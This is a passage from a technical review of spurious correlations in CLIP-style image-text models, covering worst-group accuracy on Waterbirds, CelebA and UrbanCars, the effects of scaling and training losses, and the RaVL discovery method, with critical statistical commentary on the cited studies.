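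They trained a ResNet-50 on each set with CLIP's loss and tested it on finding a photograph of the same subject taken with a different camera type. Wrong candidates that shared the query's camera type misled the models trained on the strong set the most, and tended to mislead those trained on the weak set the least. The strong set also concentrates each combination of settings on 40 topics, so the sets differ in variety as well as correlation. Still, this comes closer to an experiment on inheritance than any comparison of finished models does.

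Public models differ in many ways at once, which makes their inherited reliance on spurious features harder to trace. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The models span 16 architectural families and 24 training datasets, the largest with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. All the tests were zero-shot, so they describe the models before fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings of the models agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

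| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size correlates more strongly with accuracy when the context agrees with the class. On UrbanCars, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 for images whose background and object both fit the car, but 0.16 for images where neither fits. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models mainly get better at exploiting context. The near-zero correlation for UrbanCars depends somewhat on prompt wording, since it rose to 0.19 with CLIP's 80 sentence templates.

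Larger models also tend to have more training data, so Sarridis and colleagues looked for models that differ only in size. They found 11 sets, which gave 26 pairwise comparisons. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them, by 2.63 points on average. Its WGA was lower on average, by 0.56 points on CelebA and 4.22 points on UrbanCars.

A larger model doesn't seem to be a reliably more robust starting point. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling reduces WGA on UrbanCars, but their results vary too much to support that conclusion. The changes range from −48.0 to +35.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 24. Even if the 26 comparisons were independent, which they aren't, the standard error would be nearly 5 points. The losses also cluster by family. The largest model had a lower WGA than the smallest in all five sets of SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, which were trained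 on Google's own web data, but a higher WGA in four of the other six sets.

On UrbanCars, models trained on curated data did not consistently have higher worst-group accuracy than models trained on unfiltered data. Models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B averaged 54.1%, compared with 78.7% for DFNDR-2B, 62.8% for DFN-2B and 49.7% for MetaCLIP2-2.5B, three curated datasets of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the gap between DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B to curation alone, but results varied widely among the curated datasets, and the averages cover different architectures.

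CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B allow a closer comparison because they come from the same project and are the same scale, but only DataComp-1B is filtered. Models trained on either dataset averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, models trained on the filtered data scored 81.1%, compared with 52.7% for those trained on the unfiltered data. So filtering might help a great deal with one spurious feature and not at all with another.

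### Two disputed cases

UrbanCars images are composites, and real photographs would be better evidence that models inherit their reliance on spurious features from pretraining. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (2024) introduced CounterAnimals to test for this reliance in real photographs. The dataset has an easy set of animals against common backgrounds and a hard set of animals against uncommon ones. All the CLIP models tested are more than 5 points less accurate on the hard set than on the easy set. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) confirms this drop, but the background may not be the reason for it.

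That paper also classified the images with OCCAM, a method that uses masks to isolate the object from its background. With or without the masks, the gap was about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 and about 6 for a ViT-H/14, both trained on filtered data. If the masks work well, something other than the background must make the animals in the hard set harder to recognise. Agarwal and colleagues name viewpoint and scale as causes, in addition to the confusion between similar species that their heatmaps showed. The masks left the gap unchanged for only some models, so the background probably accounts for part of it in others.

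The other dispute is over Yang and colleagues' finding that zero-shot CLIP does no worse on the blond men in CelebA. Sarridis and colleagues state that blond men are typically the worst group, but they publish only the lowest group result and don't identify the group.

A calculation from Zhang and Ré's results suggests a way to reconcile the two. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 had an average accuracy of 71.9% on CelebA and a WGA of 62.1%. About 85% of the people in the dataset aren't blond, so these figures are possible only if the model labels at least a quarter of the non-blond people as blond. The worst group could easily be men or women with darker hair. In that case, the low WGA would come from a misplaced threshold for "blond" and would be weak evidence that the model links hair colour with sex.

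### The background as a good bet

Fine-tuning on Waterbirds encourages a model to use the background, whatever the model has inherited. A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 0% because it misclassifies every waterbird on land and every landbird on water.

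A classifier that also uses the bird's appearance can beat a background-only rule, but it won't necessarily stop using the background. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, and calculating those probabilities from two independent pieces of evidence means multiplying their odds. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the background fits the class 95% of the time. A woodland background alone then gives odds of 19 to 1 for "landbird", so a model with the lowest possible average loss will label a duck in a wood correctly only if the duck's appearance favours "waterbird" by more than 19 to 1.

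To see what this costs, suppose the bird's appearance gives a score that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, around $+d$ for one class and $-d$ for the other. From the bird alone, accuracy would be $\Phi(d)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With the background added, accuracy becomes

$$\text{typical images: }\Phi\!\left(d+\frac{\ln 19}{2d}\right),\qquad \text{exceptions: }\Phi\!\left(d-\frac{\ln 19}{2d}\right)$$

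The table works this out for three levels of how well the embedding shows the bird.

| Accuracy from the bird alone | Typical images | Exceptions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% | 18.2% | 95.5% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 55.3% | 97.0% |
| 99% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

In the middle row, a model that ignored the background would be 90% accurate on every group. Using the background raises its average accuracy by 7 percentage points but lowers its accuracy on the exceptions by 35. This is the expected result of training to minimize average loss, because the exceptions are only 5% of the images and the gains on the other 95% outweigh the added errors.

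The table also shows that the damage depends heavily on the encoder. If the embedding represents the bird clearly enough, the evidence from the bird usually outweighs the 19-to-1 odds from the spurious correlation, and the correlation does little harm.

Landbirds are more common than waterbirds in the Waterbirds data, so they outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1 on land backgrounds, while waterbirds outnumber landbirds by less than 6 to 1 on water backgrounds. Ordinary training should therefore produce the highest error rate on waterbirds pictured over land.

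Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) report results in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* that allow a rough test of the formula. They trained linear probes on frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of BFFHQ, a set of face photographs in which the label is age and a demographic attribute is spurious, and varied the share of exceptions in the training data. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) rose from 78.0% with 0.5% exceptions to 82.8% with 1%, 87.6% with 2% and 92.0% with 5%.

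Fitting $d$ to the last figure gives about 2.1, and replacing 19 with the odds for the smaller shares then predicts 80%, 84% and 88% for the other three. The reported values are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests a worst group of 250 test images and a standard error of two to three points, so the predictions are about as close as could be expected. This doesn't prove that the probe weighs evidence in this way, but that assumption is enough to explain these numbers.

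### How easily a probe can read the background

The calculation assumes that the model can identify the background perfectly, which depends on the embedding. Mertia and colleagues found that two UrbanCars images of the same class on the same type of background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The similarity falls to 0.589 if only the background differs and to 0.584 if only the class differs. Changing the background therefore moves an embedding almost as far as changing the class.

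Averages over all pairs reveal little about images near the boundary between classes, which a classifier is likely to confuse. Mertia and colleagues therefore also looked at the most similar images from different classes. Of 16 million cross-class pairs in the training set, 18.1% share a background, an accompanying object or both, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. The researchers later use these pairs to correct the embeddings.

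The similarity figures also indicate what a linear probe learns first. Suppose an embedding is the sum of a part common to all images, a class part $\pm c$, a background part $\pm b$ and unrelated variation, all mutually orthogonal. Flipping the class then lowers the average similarity by $2\lVert c\rVert^2$, and flipping the background lowers it by $2\lVert b\rVert^2$. From the similarity figures, $\lVert c\rVert^2$ is about 0.023 and $\lVert b\rVert^2$ is about 0.0205.

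A probe that starts with all weights at zero moves first along the difference between the two class averages. The backgrounds in UrbanCars fit the class in 95% of the training images and contradict it in 5%, so a class average contains 0.90 of the typical background part. The first direction is therefore proportional to $c+0.9\,b$, and the average scores in favour of the correct class are

$$\text{typical: }\lVert c\rVert^2+0.9\lVert b\rVert^2\approx 0.041,\qquad \text{exception: }\lVert c\rVert^2-0.9\lVert b\rVert^2\approx 0.005$$

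The exceptions start with about a ninth of the margin of typical images, so unrelated variation will cause many of them to be misclassified. The misleading object in UrbanCars, which this sketch leaves out, would add to these errors. Later training steps can correct some of them, because misclassified images have the largest gradients, but only one image in twenty moves the weights in that direction. A probe that stops early will rely on the background more than one that trains to the end.

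### Simplicity, memorisation and distorted features

Neural networks tend to learn simple cues before complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. Stojnić and colleagues showed how strong this bias can be in an experiment with ordinary supervised training. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings, then saved each training image with either its class's setting or a random one. The higher the probability of using the class's setting, the stronger the correlation between compression setting and class.

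A weak correlation caused no noticeable loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. As the correlation grew stronger, a ResNet-50 became less accurate on those images and more accurate on test images compressed by the same rule as the training set. The network could have learned only the objects, which were still in every image, but it increasingly relied on compression traces that are largely invisible to people. "Simple" therefore has to mean simple for the network. For a frozen encoder, how far an attribute moves the embedding is at least a rough measure of that simplicity.

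A different theory concerns models with more parameters than training examples. Such a model can fit every training image, including exceptions to the spurious correlation, and still fail on new exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed this in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). A model can reach zero training error on Waterbirds by recognising the birds, or by using the background for most images and memorising the 240 exceptions by details peculiar to each photograph.

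A simple calculation shows why a larger model favours memorising. Suppose the embedding has $p$ dimensions of random detail, each with variance $\sigma^2$. With many dimensions, the details of different images are nearly at right angles, so the weights needed to shift the scores of $m$ memorised images by 1 have a squared length of roughly

$$\lVert w\rVert^2\approx\frac{m}{p\,\sigma^2}$$

Gradient descent tends to find solutions with small weights. Memorising requires smaller weights as $p$ grows and larger weights as $m$ grows. If a classifier that relied on the bird alone would have to memorise more than 240 difficult images, one that relies on the background needs smaller weights. Memorised details don't help with new photographs, so test accuracy on the exceptions remains low even though the training error is zero.

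Kumar and colleagues (2022) described another problem, feature distortion, which arises when fine-tuning updates the encoder itself. Take a linear encoder $B$ and a new classifier $v$, so that the output for input $x$ is $v^\top Bx$. With squared error, the gradient for one training example is

$$\nabla_B\,\ell=(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top$$

Updates to the encoder $B$ therefore act only along directions present in the training inputs. If the classifier $v$ starts out random, the early updates change the features of training images to suit a poor classifier, while the features of inputs orthogonal to the training data stay the same. The final classifier then fits the altered features and may fail on unfamiliar inputs, even if the original encoder represented them well. Training the classifier first reduces this problem because updates to the encoder are then smaller and better directed.

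Kumar and colleagues considered shifts between whole datasets, not groups within one dataset. Feature distortion could explain why Yang and colleagues saw higher worst-group accuracy when they froze both encoders, but so could many other explanations.

### Where training helps and where it harms

Zhang and Ré's 2022 baselines show that the same training can produce very different results. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA), with average accuracy in brackets, for zero-shot classification, a linear probe and a plain adapter.

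| CLIP model and dataset | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 36.6% (92.2%) | 7.9% (93.5%) | 60.8% (96.0%) |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 74.0% (81.9%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 36.1% (94.2%) |
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 25.7% (87.3%) | 65.9% (97.6%) | 78.4% (97.8%) |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 62.1% (71.9%) | 28.3% (94.7%) | 36.7% (94.2%) |

Training raised average accuracy in every case, but on CelebA it always lowered WGA. The worst group after training must be blond men, because each of the other three groups makes up at least a tenth of the data, and an accuracy of 11.9% in any of them would have pulled the average below 94.7%.

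This fits the odds argument. The zero-shot model classified too many people as blond, and it learned from the training data that blond hair is uncommon, especially among men. This corrected many errors on the large groups but created new ones on blond men, who make up 0.9% of the training set. There are still about 25 times as many training images of blond men as of waterbirds on land, so a group's share of the data seems to matter more than the number of images in it.

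On Waterbirds, training could help the ViT-L/14 more, because labelled examples can correct its zero-shot bias towards "landbird". Its embeddings also seem to represent the birds more clearly, since the probe's average accuracy reached 97.6%. By the odds calculation, a clearer representation of the bird means that the background causes fewer errors on the exceptions.

The ResNet-50's collapse to 7.9% is harder to explain because its average is only 93.5%. Predicting from the background alone would average 95.0% if the embedding clearly encoded the background. If it does, the probe failed even to minimise the average error.

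The training settings are a plausible cause. Zhang and Ré tried learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 and selected the largest on every dataset, so a still larger one might have worked better. The adapter divides its similarities by a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies its scores by 100 and speeds up learning. The probe has no such multiplier and may have stopped too close to its first direction. Yang and colleagues trained the projection layers of the same ResNet-50 with ordinary cross-entropy and also got an average accuracy of 93.5%, but with a worst-group accuracy of 54.4%.

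The adapter results are evidence against overparameterisation as the main cause here. The ResNet-50 adapter has 263,424 parameters, or 55 for each Waterbirds training image, and the probe has only about two thousand, yet the adapter had much higher worst-group accuracy. Feature distortion in the encoder cannot explain the results in the table either, because the encoder was frozen throughout.

Zhang and Ré argue that if a model is accurate on a class on average but not on every group within it, the image embeddings of some groups must lie close to the class's text embedding and those of others far from it. Cross-entropy pulls each image embedding towards that text embedding, but nothing pulls the embeddings of different groups towards each other. They found that the similarity between groups of the same class correlated positively with worst-group accuracy (WGA). On CelebA, training a plain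 adapter did not bring the groups together.

The measurement is consistent with their account but doesn't establish a cause. A classifier that misclassifies one group will usually place that group far from the rest of its class, whatever caused the error. Their contrastive adapters, which pull distant images of a class together, are a more direct test of the idea.

### How the starting point changes the verdict

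Whether training appears to help also depends on the zero-shot baseline. Ranasinghe and colleagues measured the zero-shot accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models at 88.3% on waterbirds over water, 70.1% on waterbirds over land, 90.5% on landbirds over water and 99.1% on landbirds over land. Against a baseline of 70.1%, the ViT-L/14 probe's 65.9% would be a decline. The model and set-up may differ from those of Zhang and Ré, so this comparison shows only how much the conclusion can vary.

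Almost any training looks good against a very low baseline. On UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 0.00% for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and 38.71% for a linear probe. Their WGA is the lowest accuracy among the groups in which both the background and the co-occurring object are misleading. Zero-shot accuracy over all images was 50.00%, the same as guessing. Sarridis and colleagues, whose prompts named types of car, found an average WGA of 48.7% for models trained on the same OpenAI data. Mertia and colleagues weighted the two classes equally when they trained the probe, so it isn't quite plain empirical risk minimisation.

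The same team's results on BAR, a dataset of actions that mostly occur in typical places, seem to show directly that a linear probe goes from lowering worst-group accuracy (WGA) to raising it as exceptions become more common in the training data. Zero-shot WGA was 74.65%. The probe reached 70.42% when 1% of the training images were exceptions and 78.87% when 5% were. This fits the odds argument, but the three values correspond to 53, 50 and 56 correct answers out of 71, so each probe result differs from zero-shot by only three images.

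Larger tests on ImageNet suggest that training a probe harms robustness. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranks the images in each class by how strongly they show the class's spurious features. It then uses the trend across 89 models to predict a model's accuracy on the lowest-ranked images from its accuracy on the highest-ranked ones. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the lowest-ranked images minus its predicted accuracy. Fitting a linear classifier to the frozen CLIP encoder significantly lowered effective robustness. The measure accounts for accuracy on the highest-ranked images, so a general rise in accuracy cannot mask this drop.

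Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *From What to How*, with an important exception. They collected over 220 cases in which parts of CLIP's representation led it to score the wrong images highly for an ImageNet class, and compared how well text-based and trained linear classifiers separated those images from true images of the class. The text-based classifiers did better when the cause was a spurious visual feature, but worse when the class name was ambiguous, as with "crane", or when the image contained printed words. The comparison may somewhat disadvantage the trained classifiers, since the test included 50 artefacts already known to be specific to ImageNet.

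Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear probe on the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin images, to distinguish melanoma from other lesions. When they added red colouring to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The encoder's embeddings contained information about colour, and the probe learned during training to treat red as evidence against melanoma.

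### The choice of loss

How much a model relies on the background depends on the training loss as well as the data. On Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues' ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 58.1% after training with cross-entropy and 89.7% after training with CLIP's contrastive loss, with almost the same average accuracy. The formula for the contrastive loss may explain part of the difference.

In fine-tuning, every image of a class gets a caption made from the same class name. Suppose a batch contains $n_c$ captions for class $c$, all with roughly the same embedding $w_c$. For an image $u$ with label $y$, the half of the loss that compares the image with the captions is then

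$$-\log\frac{e^{u\cdot w_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{u\cdot w_c/\tau}}=-\log\frac{n_y\,e^{u\cdot w_y/\tau}}{\sum_c n_c\,e^{u\cdot w_c/\tau}}+\log n_y$$

The last term does not depend on the model's weights. The rest is cross-entropy for a classifier that multiplies each class's score by the number of its captions. The counts already account for how common each class is, so the embeddings don't need to. At test time the classifier uses the similarities without the counts, so it treats the classes as equally common.

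On Waterbirds, this moves the odds towards "waterbird" by a factor of 3.3. Given the background alone, the odds against the correct label fall from 62 to 1 to about 19 to 1 for a waterbird over land, and rise from less than 6 to 1 to about 19 to 1 for a landbird over water. Waterbirds over land were the ViT's worst group before training, so this shift should raise its WGA, though it does not change the correlation within each class.

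Class frequencies cannot explain all of the contrastive loss's effects. With the ResNet-50, it raised WGA from 54.4% under cross-entropy to 77.1%, but lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 81.3%. A model that combined the bird and the background optimally for equally common classes would still classify about 95% of typical images correctly, and these make up most of the average. Selecting checkpoints by validation WGA may have favoured one that used the background less but was also worse at recognising birds.

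## Finding spurious features that nobody has labelled

Waterbirds includes a background label for every image, so anyone can measure a model's worst-group accuracy on it. Someone who fine-tunes CLIP on their own photographs has no such labels and may not know which attribute to label. Discovery methods search for candidate attributes, usually by looking for ones whose presence correlates with a change in the model's accuracy.

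### Accuracy with and without an attribute

The simplest test compares, within one class $y$, the images that contain an attribute $s$ with those that don't:

$$\delta_y(s)=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{class }y\text{ with }s)-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{class }y\text{ without }s)$$

Keeping the comparison within a class matters. On Waterbirds, a water background helps the pre-trained CLIP ResNet-50 classify waterbirds but hurts it on landbirds, so pooling equal numbers of both birds would shrink the difference to −8.0 points.

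Yang and colleagues turned this test into a search. They ran OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object named in words, over the images. Their vocabulary came from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated scenes, minus any object that was itself a class in the fine-tuning data. For ImageNet they kept the five attributes with the largest accuracy difference in each class, ranked these across classes and inspected the top of the list. They used the training images because the validation set has only 50 per class. These are their examples for the pre-trained ResNet-50:

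| Class | Attribute | Class it is confused with | Accuracy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby pacifier | Baby | Water bottle | 62.1 points |
| Can opener | Can | Letter opener | 45.2 points |
| Eraser | Hand | Pencil case | 18.5 points |
| Whistle | Ring | Padlock | 15.2 points |
| Pencil sharpener | Pencil | Pencil case | 8.4 points |

All five attributes fail the replacement test from earlier, since a pacifier on a table is still a pacifier. The size of the pacifier effect is less certain. Yang and colleagues also give it as 69.1 points in their text and as 69.2 points on the validation set, where accuracy without a baby was 30.8%, which fits 4 correct answers out of 13. The problem was also easy to fix, since ordinary fine-tuning on pacifiers and water bottles did as well as their special training losses on both accuracy measures they report.

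The vocabulary limits what this search can find. Removing class names from it excludes every case where one class accompanies another, such as the computer mouse beside a laptop, a spurious attribute found by the automatic method in *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025). An accuracy difference can also have a cause other than the missing object. Pacifiers photographed without babies might be smaller in the frame or unusually shaped, much as the hard animals in CounterAnimals were hard for reasons besides their backgrounds.

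A person therefore has to judge each candidate, and Yang and colleagues suggest consulting heatmaps. A heatmap helps only if it compares the correct class with the relevant wrong class. *Beyond Mean Foils* (2026) examined the top region that Concept Cluster Importance picks out for CLIP. It found that this region frequently overlaps the object and supports the correct class more than the average wrong class, yet contributes more to one particular wrong class. For the pacifier, the relevant wrong class is "water bottle".

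### From named objects to clusters of regions

RaVL (region-aware vision-language learning; Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) drops the vocabulary. It requires a fine-tuned model and a validation set with class labels, but no attribute labels.

RaVL first classifies every validation image zero-shot. It then divides each image into regions, using either four quadrants or boxes from a region proposal network (a network that outlines likely objects). RoIAlign extracts an embedding for each region from the image encoder, and RaVL compares that embedding with the class texts to compute class probabilities for the region. It then clusters similar regions from the whole dataset, so that one cluster might contain flowers and another wings. In the controlled tests, Varma and colleagues tried between two and five clusters per class and kept the number that separated the regions best.

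Each cluster gets two scores. Let $p_{in}^y$ be the accuracy on images of class $y$ that contain a region from cluster $c$, and $p_{out}^y$ the accuracy on images of that class that don't. The cluster influence score uses only the classes for which $p_{in}^y<p_{out}^y$, that is, those where the feature goes with more errors. Let $E_c^y$ be the misclassified images of such a class that contain the cluster. In each of them, RaVL finds the region $r_i^{\max}$ with the highest probability for the wrong answer that the model gave, and counts how often that region belongs to $c$:

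$$H_c^y=\frac{1}{|E_c^y|}\sum_{i\in E_c^y}\mathbf{1}[r_i^{\max}\in c],\qquad H_c=\max_y H_c^y$$

RaVL discards clusters with $H_c$ below 0.25 and ranks the rest by the cluster performance gap. This is the accuracy difference again, with a weight:

$$G_c^y=\frac{2\min(n_{in}^y,n_{out}^y)}{n_{in}^y+n_{out}^y}\,\big(p_{in}^y-p_{out}^y\big),\qquad G_c=\sum_y|G_c^y|$$

Here $n_{in}^y$ and $n_{out}^y$ are the numbers of images with and without the feature. The weight is 1 if half the images of the class contain it and close to 0 if almost all or almost none do, so a cluster can't rank at the top because of chance results on a few images.

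An invented example with 200 butterflies and 200 beetles shows how the scores work for a cluster of flowers.

| Class | With flowers | Without flowers | Weight | $G_c^y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 150 images, 90% correct | 50 images, 50% correct | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Beetle | 40 images, 55% correct | 160 images, 95% correct | 0.4 | −0.16 |

The performance gap is 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36. Flowers lower accuracy only for beetles, and the model mistakes 18 beetles on flowers for butterflies. Suppose that in 12 of those images, the model rates a flower as the region most like a butterfly. The influence score is then 12/18, or 0.67, and the cluster stays on the list.

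RaVL avoids flagging core features, such as a cluster of butterfly wings visible in 160 of the butterflies and none of the beetles. If accuracy is 85% with visible wings and 60% without, the performance gap is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which on its own would suggest a weak spurious feature. But there is no class in which wings go with more errors, so the influence score has nothing to count and RaVL drops the cluster. The same rule would drop the flowers if every flower in the validation set came with a butterfly, so RaVL can only find a spurious feature if the validation set includes some exceptions, such as beetles on flowers.

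### Testing discovery on planted correlations

Nobody knows the full list of spurious features that a real model relies on, so Varma and colleagues created training data with known spurious correlations. In MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), they paired a red rectangle with one class. In COCO (everyday photographs with labelled objects), they selected training images so that two objects were correlated, such as people and couches. This gave 620 fine-tuning datasets, 520 of them from COCO. The validation images did not have these correlations.

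They fine-tuned CLIP models with ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 image encoders three times each on every dataset. They kept a combination of dataset and model only if the model learned the planted correlation in all three runs, meaning that it lost more than 10 points when the feature was missing from its own class and also when the feature appeared with another class. Of 3,720 runs, 654 qualified, covering 218 combinations. Only 12% of the COCO runs qualified, compared with 49% of the synthetic ones.

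The measure was Precision@10, the percentage of the ten most typical regions in the top-ranked cluster that contain the planted feature. The right-hand column covers the settings where the model lost more than 40 points in both ways.

| Method | All 654 settings | 168 strongest settings |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Accuracy difference, as in Yang and colleagues | 20.0 | 42.0 |
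| RaVL | 61.8 | 91.1 |

Three methods designed to find groups of misclassified whole images scored between 17.1 and 20.1 over all settings, even though they received the same regions as RaVL. The advertised 191% improvement over the closest baseline is a relative gain, from 21.2 for random ranking to 61.8 for RaVL. The right-hand column allows a more useful comparison, because there the accuracy difference works far better than chance and RaVL is still about twice as precise.

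Averages over all settings also make RaVL look somewhat better on photographs than it is. With the ResNet-50 on COCO, its precision was 46.0. Precision fell to 40.9 when regions were ranked by the performance gap without the influence score, and to 21.2 when the weight was removed as well. Most of the improvement over a plain accuracy difference therefore came from the weight, a simple correction for small groups. The influence score mattered more in the strongest COCO settings, where it raised precision from 66.7 to 83.3.

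Varma and colleagues also supplied the true regions, which were human-drawn boxes around each object for COCO and quadrants for the digits and clothes. The experiment is good evidence that RaVL can pick out a local feature when the model relies on it, the regions are accurate and the validation set contains exceptions. It doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, because it leaves out the models that did not learn the planted correlation. Those were the large majority for COCO, and a practitioner doesn't know in advance which kind of model they have. The experiment may also understate RaVL's accuracy, because a model may have learned other spurious features, and finding one of those would count as a miss.

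### Candidates in existing models

RaVL also found candidate spurious features in twelve models that Varma and colleagues had not trained. Ten were CLIP models classifying photographs from SUN397, a dataset covering 397 types of scene, and a proposal network supplied the image regions. For CLIP ViT-B/16, RaVL found a cluster of shop signs with text, and the model's accuracy on fast-food restaurants was 48.2 points higher when the picture contained such a sign. Other models were more accurate on indoor pubs when people were present (24.3 points), on restaurant patios when there were chairs (23.3 points) and on outdoor chicken coops when there were green plants and fences (18.3 points).

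Each class has 50 test images on average. Even if a feature splits them evenly, the standard error of the accuracy difference can reach 14 points. The difference for signs is well beyond that, but the differences for the other three examples are less than two standard errors from zero. Whether the features are spurious is also debatable. A fast-food restaurant without a sign is still a fast-food restaurant, but some people might hesitate to call an empty terrace a restaurant patio. RaVL automates the search for features, but a person still has to judge whether they are spurious.

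The performance gap is a sum of absolute values, so it is almost never zero, even for a feature that has no effect. Varma and colleagues nevertheless take the nonzero gaps of all twelve models as evidence that every one had learned spurious correlations. If a feature with no effect appears in 5 of the 50 images of a class on which the model is 60% accurate, chance alone contributes about 0.037 to $G_c$. Over 200 classes, that adds up to more than 7. By comparison, the top clusters on SUN397 had an average gap of 9.9.

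The medical example concerns PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. Its ResNet-50 version detected an enlarged heart on chest X-rays 15.3 percentage points more often when metal clips from the patient's clothing were visible. A cue like this could plausibly mislead a diagnosis, but the evidence is weak. The model recognised only 14.0% of the enlarged hearts. The overall accuracy implies that there were about 110 such images, so the comparison depends on roughly 15 correct answers. The heart labels also came from another model instead of a radiologist, and that model might respond to clips too.

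### Training the model to ignore a region

The second stage of RaVL fine-tunes the model again, using the top-ranked cluster. A region proposal network divides the training images into regions, and RaVL assigns each region to an existing cluster. Regions in the top cluster form the spurious set $S_i$ of image $i$, and all its other regions form $R_i$. Each image also gets a class $\hat y_i$ if its caption mentions one.

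Write $\sigma(r,y)=e^{f(r)\cdot g(y)/\tau}$ for the similarity between a region and a class name, where $f$ and $g$ are the region and text embeddings. Let $\sigma_m(R,y)$ be the highest such value among the regions in $R$, and $S$ all the spurious regions in the batch. One new term compares an image's remaining regions with the class names in the batch:

$$L_R^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_m(R_i,\hat y_i)}{\sum_j\sigma_m(R_i,\hat y_j)+\sum_{r\in S}\max_k\sigma(r,\hat y_k)}$$

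The numerator requires only one region to match the class, because leaves and twigs needn't look like a butterfly. The left-hand sum in the denominator pushes the remaining regions away from the other class names. The right-hand sum penalizes spurious regions for resembling any class name, so training moves the flowers away from "butterfly".

The other new term compares one class name with the regions in the batch:

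$$L_A^i=-\log\frac{\sigma_m(R_i,\hat y_i)}{\sigma_m(R_i,\hat y_i)+\sum_{j:\hat y_j\neq\hat y_i}\sigma_m(R_j,\hat y_i)+\sum_{r\in S}\sigma(r,\hat y_i)}$$

To lower it, a butterfly region has to match "butterfly" better than any region of a beetle image does, and better than the flowers do. The full loss adds the two terms to CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$L=\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\lambda)\sum_i\big(L_R^i+L_A^i\big)$$

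Varma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8, froze the text encoder and trained the image encoder. The method depends on the first stage finding the right cluster. If the top cluster contained wings, the loss would train the model to ignore them.

They therefore report results only for COCO settings in which discovery had worked. Of 363 settings, 192 had a precision above 0.6 and 106 had one above 0.8, and the table covers those 106. They also introduced region accuracy, which measures how often the model predicts a region's object label correctly when it classifies each region by itself. Worst-group region accuracy is the lowest region accuracy on any group.

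| Training | Image average | Image WGA | Region average | Region WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 64.6% | 31.0% | 72.9% | 47.4% |
| Fine-tuning with upsampling | 66.7% | 37.7% | 74.7% | 52.8% |
| Yang and colleagues' image losses | 69.2% | 30.7% | 76.8% | 50.5% |
| RaVL | 70.2% | 40.8% | 79.5% | 58.5% |

Upsampling shows the minority groups more often during training. The groups here were pseudo-groups from RaVL's own first stage, so the comparison isolates the effect of the new loss. RaVL gains 3.1 points of WGA over upsampling, which is the reported 8.2% relative gain. The reported 10.8% relative gain for regions is 5.7 points. Once the groups are known, upsampling alone provides 6.7 of the 9.8 points that RaVL gains over standard fine-tuning.

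The advantage also varies considerably. Over the 192 settings with a precision above 0.6, it falls to 1.3 points. Within the 106, it is 4.7 points for the ResNet-101 but 0.6 for the ResNet-50. For the ResNet-50, it rises to 7.6 points among models that had lost more than 20 points to the planted feature. The special loss may well be worth using when a model relies strongly on the spurious feature and the right cluster has been found. But even RaVL's WGA of 40.8% is poor for tasks with two to five classes, and with two classes it is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

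### Cues that have no location

Varma and colleagues designed RaVL for local features and state that it is not meant for global ones such as brightness or a person's sex. It would therefore be unsuitable for CelebA or for the red colouring that misled the melanoma classifier.

Dreyer and colleagues found that colouring by taking apart the embedding instead of the picture. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 30,000 directions, or components, and at most 64 could be active for any image. If component $j$ has activation $a_j$ and the model gives the image a score $y$ for some class, the contribution of the component is approximately

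$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

A component's contribution is an estimate of how far the score would fall if the component were zero. For each class, the study recorded every component's usual contribution on true members. It then examined images from outside the class that still scored highly, and flagged any component that contributed more than three standard deviations above its usual level. People inspected the flagged components to decide what they represented.

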